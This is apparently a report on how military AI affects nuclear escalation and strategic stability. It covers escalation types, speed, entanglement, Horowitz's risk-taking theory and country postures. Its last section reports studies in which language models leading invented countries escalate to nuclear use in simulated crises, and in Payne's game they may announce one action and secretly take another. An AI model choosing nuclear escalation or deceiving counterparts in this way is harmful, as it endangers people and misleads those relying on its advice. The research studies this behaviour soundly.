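A state might also come to fear for its nuclear forces during a conventional war. CNAS includes this danger among its three areas of risk, and AI may affect this area first, because states are more willing to automate conventional weapons than nuclear ones. When *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) was published, many researchers had written about the technical, legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, but few had studied how these weapons would affect strategic stability.

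### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in scope or intensity and crosses a threshold that at least one side considers important. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer divide escalation into the usual three kinds.

Escalation is deliberate if a state intends it. For example, Arden's drone swarms might break through Belmar's army in two days, and Belmar might fire a nuclear weapon at one of Arden's bases to force a ceasefire. Belmar's leaders would make that decision themselves, but AI would have put them in a position where nuclear use seemed better than defeat.

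Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately takes an action that it does not expect its opponent to see as escalatory, but the opponent does. For example, Arden's targeting software might recommend an attack on a radar that guides Belmar's air defences, and a commander might approve it. If Belmar also uses the radar to detect nuclear attacks, it may conclude that Arden is about to launch one.

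Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. One of Arden's autonomous boats might mistake a Belmar coastguard ship for an attacker and sink it, even though nobody in Arden wanted a fight.

Each kind needs a different remedy. Better testing might have prevented the sinking, but it would not have saved the radar, because the targeting software worked as intended. A warning from Belmar about the radar's second purpose might have saved the radar, but it would not stop a leader who chooses nuclear use to avoid defeat.

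One crisis can involve more than one kind of escalation. James Johnson's 2020 article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, gives the example of a non-state group that attacks a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) while posing as someone else, provoking a deliberate response. Horowitz and colleagues call it catalytic escalation when a third party sets two states against each other. During heavy fighting, a third party could hack one side's autonomous weapons and use them to strike targets that side had so far spared. The state that was hit would have little time to work out who was responsible.

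### Faster war and looser control

Horowitz set out the best-known argument about speed in a 2019 article called "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a research centre's summary of his talk on the subject, says he concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons. They could make military operations faster, and they could reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. With his co-authors on the 2019 CNAS paper, he describes how speed could lead to nuclear use:

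1. Software reacts faster than people do. An autonomous aircraft might be better at avoiding air defences or winning a dogfight, and many small advantages like this would let Arden's forces as a whole move faster.
2. Belmar's leaders begin to fear that they could lose the war, or lose their own lives or their links to their forces, before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons.
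3. To make sure they can still respond, they raise the alert level of their nuclear forces, adopt launch on warning, allow field commanders to launch, or automate part of the process. They may also plan to strike first.
4. A false alarm or a minor clash can now lead to nuclear use more easily, because fewer people have to agree and they have less time to notice a mistake.

If AI shortens a war, it can cut leaders' spare time by an even larger proportion. Suppose Belmar's army could hold out for ten days against ordinary forces. Its leaders need 12 hours to find out what is happening at the front and another 24 to deliberate and send orders, so they have 204 hours to spare. If AI lets Arden win in two days, they have only 12. The war is one-fifth as long, but they have one-seventeenth of the spare time because they still need 36 hours to gather reports and respond.

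Belmar could use AI to win back some of that time. If software cut the reporting delay from 12 hours to two, the leaders would have 22 hours to spare instead of 12. Horowitz and colleagues add that a clearer view of Arden's forces could reassure Belmar that no surprise attack was coming, and that Arden would have less reason to try one if it knew Belmar could see it. But they warn that automation that helps one side may be harmful once both have it. If Arden answers Belmar's faster reporting with faster attacks, both may end up with less time than before.

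Lonergan points out that speed also makes a threat more convincing, because the enemy has little chance of stopping a very fast response. But deterrence requires reassurance as well. Belmar has to believe that it will escape punishment if it backs down, and it may doubt this if Arden's forces act too quickly for anyone to call them off.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz thought conventional autonomy might pose a "large risk" to crisis stability, because a country that fights at machine speed can win faster but can also lose faster. Belmar expects the balance of forces to determine which happens. In the 1950s the United States planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major war, partly because the Soviet bloc had larger armies. A nuclear-armed state that fell far behind in military AI might also plan for early nuclear use. In 2009 two Russian strategists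 wrote that robotic systems could one day be as effective on the battlefield as nuclear weapons. But much of the technology is commercial and spreads quickly, so AI might instead help the weaker side catch up, which could let it rely less on its nuclear weapons.

### Would leaders really loosen control?

Horowitz himself gives the main replies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. States planning for nuclear use usually imagine a conventional war that has gone badly, so their plans already allow for stress and haste. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options and want to decide for themselves when a war crosses a threshold.

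The reply about war plans is correct but incomplete. A rapid conventional defeat does not destroy submarines at sea, and a state that can still retaliate next week does not have to decide today whether to use nuclear weapons. But a war plan that assumed ten days of fighting may be of little use if the war lasts only two days.

The reply about leaders is weaker, because some of them have given up some control before. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances. The United States and Russia also keep missiles ready to fire on warning. Leaders seem to value control highly until they fear being unable to respond at all, and the speed argument is about that fear.

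Another objection is that some weapons may shorten decision time more than AI does. In his AI Frontiers commentary, Singer points to boost-glide hypersonic weapons such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. They can manoeuvre around sensors and so get closer before anyone detects them, although they are not much faster than intercontinental missiles. Singer wants arms control to concentrate on these weapons, but he also says that AI helps them navigate and adjust their flight, so the two technologies are hard to separate.

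Hypersonic weapons and AI also put pressure on different decisions. A boost-glide weapon leaves a leader minutes less to judge a single attack, while AI in conventional forces could leave a leader days less to negotiate before the army collapses. Hypersonic weapons are probably the greater danger in the first case, but they do little to explain why a leader in the second might give launch authority to a general.

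Horowitz considers AI distinctive because people may hand their judgement to the software just when speed leaves them least able to check it. He also makes an exception to his point about war plans, saying that even a purely conventional war could put a state's nuclear forces at risk if the state runs them through the same command systems as its conventional forces.

### Attacks on shared sensors and networks

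James Acton examined this problem in a 2018 article, "Escalation through Entanglement". Entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces and their support systems, is common. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States assigns nuclear-capable stealth bombers to conventional attacks on ships.

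Arden might attack one of Belmar's satellites only because it helps Belmar shoot down Arden's conventional missiles. But Belmar would also lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, and it could not tell from the damage whether Arden was preparing one. It might also worry that its communications would fail next, and that an order to retaliate would never reach its forces.

People could make this mistake without AI, but AI could make it more likely in several ways. SIPRI argues that the danger grows if AI leads either the attacker or the victim to think an attack on entangled systems is more likely to succeed. One example is a sophisticated cyberattack on a military satellite network.

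Software may also select a target whose nuclear role is missing from its data. Horowitz and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon that hits a regional command post with links to the nuclear command system, or a cyber tool that "stumbles into" a sensitive military network. Arden could give its software a list of sites to avoid, but Arden would first have to know which sites have a nuclear role. Belmar has good reason to keep that secret, since Arden could use the same list to choose targets in a nuclear war.

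Belmar's own software may not help it interpret the attack either. SIPRI distinguishes between puzzles, which AI can solve by combining data, and mysteries, such as another government's intentions. A program can calculate where a missile will land because missiles obey physical laws. It can also correctly report that an explosion has disabled a radar, but Belmar's leaders need to know why Arden attacked it.

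Several states have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks, and Su and colleagues list some of these statements. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review referred to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and a 2022 North Korean law allows pre-emptive nuclear use. In November 2024 Russia revised its doctrine to put more emphasis on attacks from the air and space, and explicitly mentioned drones. These policies are meant partly to frighten opponents, so they are poor predictors of what a government would do. But they show that an attack on a radar or a satellite could cross a threshold that the attacker had not considered nuclear.

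In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that attacks on entangled or even nuclear-capable forces do not lead automatically to nuclear war. It is less reassuring about a war between Russia and the United States, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the attack on the radars with a nuclear strike.

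The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer comparison, because both countries have nuclear weapons. The BrahMos missiles that India fired reportedly had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, and a ceasefire soon followed. Pakistan had very little time to judge what the missiles carried because they were supersonic and travelled a short distance. Better target recognition would not have made them arrive sooner. But if AI makes such missiles more accurate, a government may be more willing to fire them at targets close to an enemy's nuclear command.

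### Johnson's model of inadvertent escalation

In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson brings the arguments about speed and entanglement into a broader model. He starts from the political scientist Barry Posen's 1991 argument that NATO could have threatened Soviet nuclear forces in a conventional war without meaning to. Posen's explanation had three parts, and Johnson considers how AI might affect each.

The first is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. If Arden automates its air force for defence, Belmar sees that the aircraft could also attack faster, and it cannot inspect their software to learn how Arden means to use them.

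AI could also affect the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face. It could reduce some of this by sorting data, or add to it through errors and convincing fakes. Johnson emphasizes false information online, which could inflame the public and mislead leaders during a crisis.

The last is military doctrine that favours attack. If commanders believe that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, they will plan for early attacks on the enemy's sensors and command posts, which are often the most entangled targets. Singer compares this to the years before the First World War, when many European leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief helped to hurry them into war in 1914, although the technologies in fact favoured the defender. Singer sees a similar belief about AI today, which could also hasten war even if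 it is equally wrong.

Johnson tentatively concluded in a 2020 article that, other things being equal, more automation and less human decision-making will probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, though he acknowledged that the discussion is largely theoretical and speculative. The model is useful because it shows how several moderate dangers could reinforce one another. For example, Arden's faster aircraft might alarm Belmar, poor information might make the alarm worse, and a doctrine of early attack might leave no time to correct it.

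The main weakness of Johnson's argument is that AI could also lower the risk from some of these factors. Better information could calm a crisis, and a state that knows its defences are strong may feel less need to attack first. The conclusion also depends on which tasks are automated. Software that fires without human approval removes a human decision, but using software to find a hidden convoy may give people more time to decide. Johnson's model does not measure any of these effects, so it cannot show which would be larger.

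### What players did in crisis games

Wargames let researchers watch people deal with such a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND game about a conventional conflict in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The players chose how much freedom to give their machines and changed the settings to signal resolve to the other side. The machines' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

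Players gave machines more freedom to fire as a signal meant to deter. This made their threats harder to take back, much like Kahn's driver who throws away the steering wheel. In a fast-moving conflict, however, it also made unwanted escalation more likely, because it removed the person who might have stopped a mistake.

Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An ally or an enemy may doubt a country's commitment if it sends only machines and risks no lives.

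The game shows that people can plausibly escalate this way, but not how likely that is. The designers had to decide how quickly the machines would act and what they would treat as an attack, and different assumptions might have led to less escalation. One game also cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with ordinary forces. Because the conflict was conventional, the game is weak evidence that players would have gone on to use nuclear weapons. Wong and colleagues call for wargames on more scenarios.

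CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later set of crisis simulations, from early 2023, with a stronger design for testing cause and effect. The think tank ran them as a randomised trial, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The difference had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which tended to combine several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

The two results are compatible because RAND's players had to manage fast machines in a conflict, while the CSIS trial tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI. The CSIS finding is mainly evidence against the idea that a rival's progress in AI is enough to change how people handle a crisis. It is less informative about leaders who are watching their own army collapse. A trial can also miss small effects or ones that appear only in rare and extreme cases, which are the cases that matter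 most in nuclear strategy.

In a separate study for the US Air Force, RAND concluded that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence rather than causing it, and that small improvements in capability are rarely decisive. The risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate the older causes of war. By this reasoning, AI alone would be unlikely to turn a stable relationship into a nuclear crisis, but it would be more dangerous in a crisis that already involved hypersonic missiles, attacks on satellites and a leader who feared defeat.

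### The 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran is the largest test so far of AI in conventional war. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israeli forces struck thousands more. Both used AI to track large numbers of moving objects and assign targets. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles. It also used AI to track tankers and American helicopters, among other things.

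Singer argues that nobody has linked the decision to go to war, or the use of AI in that war, to the nuclear dangers that many researchers study. The war shows that two nuclear-armed states can use AI on a very large scale without a nuclear detonation. It also supports his view that militaries want AI mainly to find and hit moving conventional targets.

The conflict with Iran is a poor test of the speed argument, however, which concerns a nuclear-armed state that fears rapid defeat. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor Israel feared rapid defeat. The conflict is also a poor test of entanglement. An American strike on an Iranian radar could not have blinded a nuclear warning system or cut leaders off from nuclear forces, because Iran had neither.

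Singer cites a military analysis that described the conflict as a "90-second war" that went on for months. Each cycle of finding and striking a target was extremely fast, but the war as a whole was not. This weakens the part of the speed argument that links faster engagements to a faster defeat, because a country can lose many individual fights in seconds and still have weeks to negotiate.

The pace of the strikes is less reassuring. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is about one every four minutes. Many people can review targets at once, but even careful reviewers make some mistakes. If one target in every 1,000 had an unrecognised link to an enemy's nuclear forces, a campaign of that size would hit ten of them. Iran had no such targets, but Russia or China might have many.

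The hunt for Iran's missiles also resembled the situation that nuclear strategists fear. American drones circled overhead, and Iranian crews tried to fire their hidden missiles before the drones could find and destroy them. This pressure to fire quickly did not start the war, which was already under way. But if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, Iran's leaders would have had to choose between losing the missiles and letting the crews fire without an order.

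## Which states would take risks with AI in their nuclear forces

Michael Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that the more a state fears for its second-strike capability, the riskier the automation it will accept. Horowitz develops this into a theory about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, focusing on uses that could make a war escalate at machine speed. He adds that the danger changes over time because people usually trust a new technology too much or too little.

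### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Suppose a program that identifies missile launches is right 80% of the time. An officer who treats it as 95% reliable will stop looking for its mistakes, while one who treats it as 50% reliable will ignore good warnings. Horowitz expects armed forces to make both errors in turn.

Horowitz calls the early years of a technology the automation bias period, when enthusiasm is high, the technology is immature, and users let it make judgements they should make themselves. He thinks AI is most likely to harm strategic stability during this period. Operators might believe a false alarm, or leaders might take chances in a crisis because they overrate what their AI surveillance can detect.

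Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap. The technology keeps improving, but people now trust it too little, so they typically err by rejecting good help. For example, officers might ignore a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With more experience, users reach calibration, where their trust roughly matches the technology's performance.

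Horowitz presents the model as a simplification. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily without a period of inflated hopes, and early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a useful technology. He also thinks a little distrust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

The order of the stages is uncertain. In the nine-country experiment that Horowitz ran with Lauren Kahn, people with the least knowledge of AI followed its advice less often than people with moderate knowledge. That suggests distrust comes before overconfidence, whereas the model starts with overconfidence. Both could be true, since the experiment compared individuals at one moment and the model describes organisations over many years. But in that case the experiment gives the model little direct support.

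### A forecast that failed

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest if AI is good enough to attract militaries but still unreliable. If progress is slow, they will not field it, and if progress is fast, they may soon have a reliable version. He cites a 2017 survey to show how much experts disagree about the pace. The survey, later published by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), covered 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. On average, they expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, and answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85.

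AI proved major open theorems within ten years of the survey, earlier than even the low end of that range. AI Impacts' *Some survey results* explains that the question concerned a narrow task. A forecast for the whole job of a mathematician should have been later than the forecast for that task.

Militaries may therefore not have decades to become calibrated. An officer who has learned the faults of one program may soon be using another that fails in different ways, and overconfidence could return with each upgrade. Faster progress could also make nuclear forces easier to find. Horowitz writes that the threat from AI surveillance would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assumed. A state that lost confidence in its submarines might become more willing to take risks. AI's success in mathematics is only weak evidence that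 this will happen, because proving theorems does not require advances in related technologies such as batteries.

AI's success at solving famous math problems is weak evidence that it would be reliable at missile warning, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can test a warning program against real nuclear attacks. Leaders who have watched AI solve these problems may overlook this difference and trust it too much for missile warning.

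### Why vulnerability tempts a state

A state with hidden submarines can safely reject a warning program that is faster but gives more false alarms, while a state with a few missiles in silos may feel it cannot. Horowitz also considers how much a state relies on nuclear weapons. A state with weak conventional forces may expect to need nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Reliance is a separate cause of risk-taking, because a state whose missiles would survive any attack can still depend on them heavily. Analysts who can choose whichever cause suits the case can explain the behaviour of almost any nuclear-armed state.

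A state with vulnerable nuclear forces could automate them, but it could also build more missiles, hide them better or buy submarines. Horowitz suggests in a note that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, cutting arsenals could make those uses more attractive.

A state might also add AI to its nuclear forces out of what Su and colleagues describe as the fear of being left behind. A secure state could feel this fear too.

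In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz advised listeners to worry about North Korea rather than the United States. He also raised a problem for his own theory, which is that perhaps only the United States really trusts its ability to retaliate, since Russia and China have feared an American strike on their leaders for decades. Every other nuclear-armed state, except possibly Britain and France, might then have a reason to loosen control. The theory would still distinguish the United States from the rest but would be less useful for telling the others apart.

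### Autocrats who distrust their soldiers

Autocratic governments often fear their own armed forces, and some promote officers for loyalty rather than skill. Horowitz thinks this could make AI attractive to them, because machines reduce the number of people they have to rely on. An autocrat who worries that a missile crew secretly opposes the regime and would refuse to fire could have software take over some of the steps in a launch.

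The opposing view is that leaders want control above all and will not share launch authority with any person or machine. Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues in *Untied Hands* that leaders avoid commitments that would leave them no way out of a crisis. Peter W. Singer makes a similar argument about autocrats in his AI Frontiers commentary. An autocrat who trusts no general also has little reason to trust a program, since other people must write, install and maintain it. Horowitz acknowledges that the desire for control seems to have been the stronger influence so far.

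The two views conflict less if deciding on a strike is treated separately from carrying it out. A dictator could remain the only person able to order a launch and use software to replace officers who might disobey. This would give the dictator more control, and the dictator could still truthfully promise that a human makes the decision. But nobody would be left to question a mistaken order. Reiter's and Singer's arguments are therefore strong against letting a machine decide to launch, but much weaker against using one only to carry out a human's order.

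There is some evidence of this motive in China. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports on an analysis of Chinese procurement that found the country's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm them. Decision-support AI is meant to help with this. However, the finding concerns the armed forces in general, and the leaders' motives are inferred.

Regime type is also hard to separate from vulnerability. The United States, Britain and France are democracies with relatively secure forces, while Russia, China and North Korea are autocracies that fear an American attack. Either factor could explain a difference between the two groups.

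### Whether complex systems must fail

According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons.

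Suppose Arden's command network contains 50 AI programs, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Engineers can test all 50 programs separately, but the programs form 1,225 pairs, and some faults may appear only when a particular pair interacts. Adding a program to watch the others would create 50 more pairs.

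However, a fault does not always lead to a nuclear launch. Warning systems failed several times during the Cold War without causing a war. Horowitz writes that if this was mostly luck, adding AI may be inherently risky, but if it was due to planning and training, people may be able to manage the risk. The record fits both explanations. Normal accident theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet.

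In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz gave a version of this argument as a reason he might be wrong. He said militaries may add many small AI programs, all good but imperfect, whose interactions are hard to track. But he was sceptical of a risk that nobody could describe. That is a fair complaint, though Perrow argued that designers cannot list every interaction in advance. Analysts could still measure how many programs share data and how long operators have to stop a fault.

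This danger would affect secure states as well. It may even be greater for the United States, which has hundreds of NC3 systems and a large supply of AI to connect to them. Confidence that it can retaliate might keep a state from taking risks deliberately, but it might not protect the state from risks that build up unnoticed.

### The United States, Britain and France

The American government's official position fits the theory well. The government has promised human control and has been interested in AI mainly for support. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, spoke of using AI to automate data collection and share data faster with allies, according to War on the Rocks. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found signs of AI being used to diagnose faults, maintain bombers and manage the nuclear stockpile. But the United States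 issued no new nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman thinks its position may be changing as the government puts competitiveness in AI ahead of regulation.

Some American experts are less confident about their country's forces. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could threaten American submarines, and argued for road-mobile missiles. A similar fear led Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin to propose automated retaliation in 2019. Both proposals respond to the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, but only the second would give more power to a machine. Horowitz has inside knowledge of American thinking from his time at the Pentagon, but he is not an independent judge of how cautious that thinking is.

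All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, so British confidence in them could fall quickly if AI made submarines much easier to find. A House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI might threaten second-strike capabilities. Asked in 2025 about AI in NC3, the defence ministry did not say whether Britain would use it. The ministry replied that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks of AI "in sensitive applications". A European Leadership Network study of the British debate urges the government to invest in research on how AI models reach their results.

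French officials stress a human chain of command, and in January 2025 a defence ethics committee called for clear chains of responsibility, but both were discussing military AI in general or autonomous weapons. Apart from France's 2022 promise with Britain and the United States, little public evidence exists about its plans for nuclear AI.

### Russia and the Poseidon torpedo

Russian officials also favour human control, at least for now. In 2021 experts at a defence ministry research centre wrote that AI should help analyse the situation when nuclear use is being considered, but that officials should make the final decision. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes them and reports a consensus in Russian military and political circles that humans should keep full control. Russians still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and NC3. Zatsepina does not claim to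 know how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear systems.

Outsiders who think Russia is likely to take such risks base that view mostly on two weapons programmes, the Soviet Perimeter system and Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz writes that Poseidon could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. This might help a state with few nuclear weapons to retaliate, but there would be no crew to notice if something went wrong. In the 2026 interview, Horowitz said some public sources suggested Russia had at least tested Poseidon, though he had many questions about how it would operate.

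Poseidon fits the theory poorly, because Russia already has many missiles in silos, on trucks and aboard submarines and hardly needs a torpedo to retaliate. Horowitz points instead to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Fear of future American missile defences would explain Poseidon at least as well, since those defences cannot stop a torpedo.

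Russian ideas about deterrence may matter too. Zatsepina explains that the Russian term for deterrence is closer in meaning to "strategic restraining", and that Russian doctrine values keeping an opponent uncertain about how, when and where Russia will respond. A weapon whose status and autonomy are unclear could add to that uncertainty even if it never entered service. Zatsepina also describes a long-standing Russian urge to catch up with and overtake the United States, which could encourage Russia to adopt AI even if its missiles were safe from attack.

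### China's fear of missing an attack

China's official position has become vaguer since the Biden–Xi statement of 2024. In a November 2025 white paper, according to Saalman, China returned to older wording about human control of "relevant weapon systems". The paper also describes efforts to improve early warning and rapid response.

Chinese experts have worried for years that AI could weaken nuclear retaliation. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could cause instability just by making retaliation less credible. They suggested that a threatened state could deceive its enemy or attack the enemy's sensors, but warned that this might lead to accidental escalation. They also thought better reconnaissance could help by giving leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other.

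Another concern in China is a warning system that misses a real attack. Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) drew on 904 Chinese technical writings about AI, most of which showed more concern about this error than about false alarms. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* adds that a 2020 Chinese military text treats rapid response and high alert as essential and hardly mentions false alarms.

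This fits Horowitz's theory, because a state with a small arsenal could lose most of it in an attack it failed to notice. But technical writings show which problems engineers were trying to solve, not what China's leaders would accept. A 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation argues that China's move towards launch on warning gives it more reason to process warning data with AI, although Chinese experts still disagree about the dangers.

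Procurement records show what China's military has tried to buy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 Chinese purchase records from 2020, or about 0.5%. Over a third were for autonomous vehicles, and command software and automated targeting were among the least common purchases. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* covers thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes newer requests, including one for a system that uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

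None of this suggests that China is trying to automate nuclear launch, though contracts for that would probably be secret.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India's government has said very little about AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman points out that a 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers many military uses of AI but never uses the word "nuclear". Retired officers have been more open, calling for human oversight and arguing against letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself.

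India stores Agni missiles in canisters that allow it to keep nuclear warheads attached, and it has reportedly discussed buying a long-range warning radar from Russia. Some analysts infer from the canisters and the radar talks that India is preparing for launch on warning, despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. AI has no known part in these plans.

Horowitz names Pakistan as a state that might be tempted by automation. In public, however, Pakistan has endorsed the 2024 document on human control and proposed international rules for autonomous weapons that include effective oversight. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the Pakistani researchers Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue that opaque AI advice pushes leaders towards action. They give the example of a program that reports a 94% chance of a launch when nobody can reconstruct how it reached that figure.

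Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster, because it had so little time to assess an Indian missile in 2025. But Pakistan has other options, and has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, partly to get past Indian missile defences.

North Korea should be one of the theory's clearest cases, but it provides the least evidence. It has published no clear position on nuclear AI, and its experts have no open debate that outsiders can follow. Horowitz says he has no idea what North Korea thinks about the subject. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Horowitz would expect such a policy from a vulnerable state, but the law does not mention AI, and "automatic" could mean that officers follow orders written in advance.

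### What would count against the theory

The strongest evidence against the theory would be a state that automated early even though its nuclear forces were secure. For example, the United States might put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed bomber, or let software confirm an attack without an officer checking the sensor data, while its submarines were still very hard to find. Using AI to schedule repairs would not count, because the theory concerns dangerous uses.

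If a vulnerable state chose not to automate, that would also count against Horowitz's argument, provided the state could afford to automate and had not made its forces safer in another way, such as by building more missiles. He also expects less secure states to be more reluctant to accept agreements on human control. China and Pakistan have endorsed human control, which is mild evidence against this prediction, although neither promise is legally binding or easy to verify.

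China may provide the best test, because its arsenal is growing while its political system stays much the same. If states take risks with AI mainly because they doubt they could retaliate after an attack, China's interest in risky AI should fall as its forces become harder to destroy. If that interest keeps rising, distrust of its own officers or competition with the United States would be a better explanation. But Chinese leaders might feel no safer with more missiles if American surveillance improved just as quickly.

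Researchers would therefore have to measure a state's confidence separately from its use of AI, for instance from its alert levels, how it disperses its missiles and what its experts write. If they inferred a state's fear from its adoption of AI, and then used that fear to explain the adoption, no evidence could count against the theory. Secrecy also makes the theory harder to test. Perimeter became widely known in the West only after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the lack of reports about a similar system today is weak evidence that none exists.

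## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces have begun to use commercial language models for analysis and planning. Researchers can test these models by describing a crisis, telling the model which country it leads or advises, and recording how often it gives each answer.

Such a test measures a model's choices under a given prompt, not a government's behaviour. Panda and Reddie (2026) go further in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, arguing that it is a mistake to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement.

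Kenneth Payne, whose study drew the most attention, makes more modest claims than many of the headlines about it. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions.

### The first games

Research on language models in simulated nuclear crises began with two studies in 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play games in which eight invented countries went through a 14-day crisis. In each game, one model ran all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone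 through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated U.S.-China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers replaced all these models long ago. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar escalation in 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Those models are now out of date too.

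In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users could prevent the escalation. They reran part of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate quickly because its developers had done less to train it against harmful answers. They added fewer than 50 words to the original instructions of about 1,800 words, telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. The eight countries took about six nuclear actions over ten games under the original settings, and none with the added instructions.

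Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a careful user can restrain one model in one game. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. A hurried or hostile user could perhaps also make a model more aggressive with as few words as the 50 that calmed this one.

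### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a cautious young president, while Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable leader.

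Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would really do. The two did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

Because both sides moved at the same time, each had to guess what the other would do. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the number that ranked it. A side won outright if it gained enough territory.

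| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's games in which it reached a given level at least once. Each model played only 14 games, counting the one against itself twice. Claude reached tactical use in 12 games (86%) and Gemini in 11 (79%), a difference of one game.

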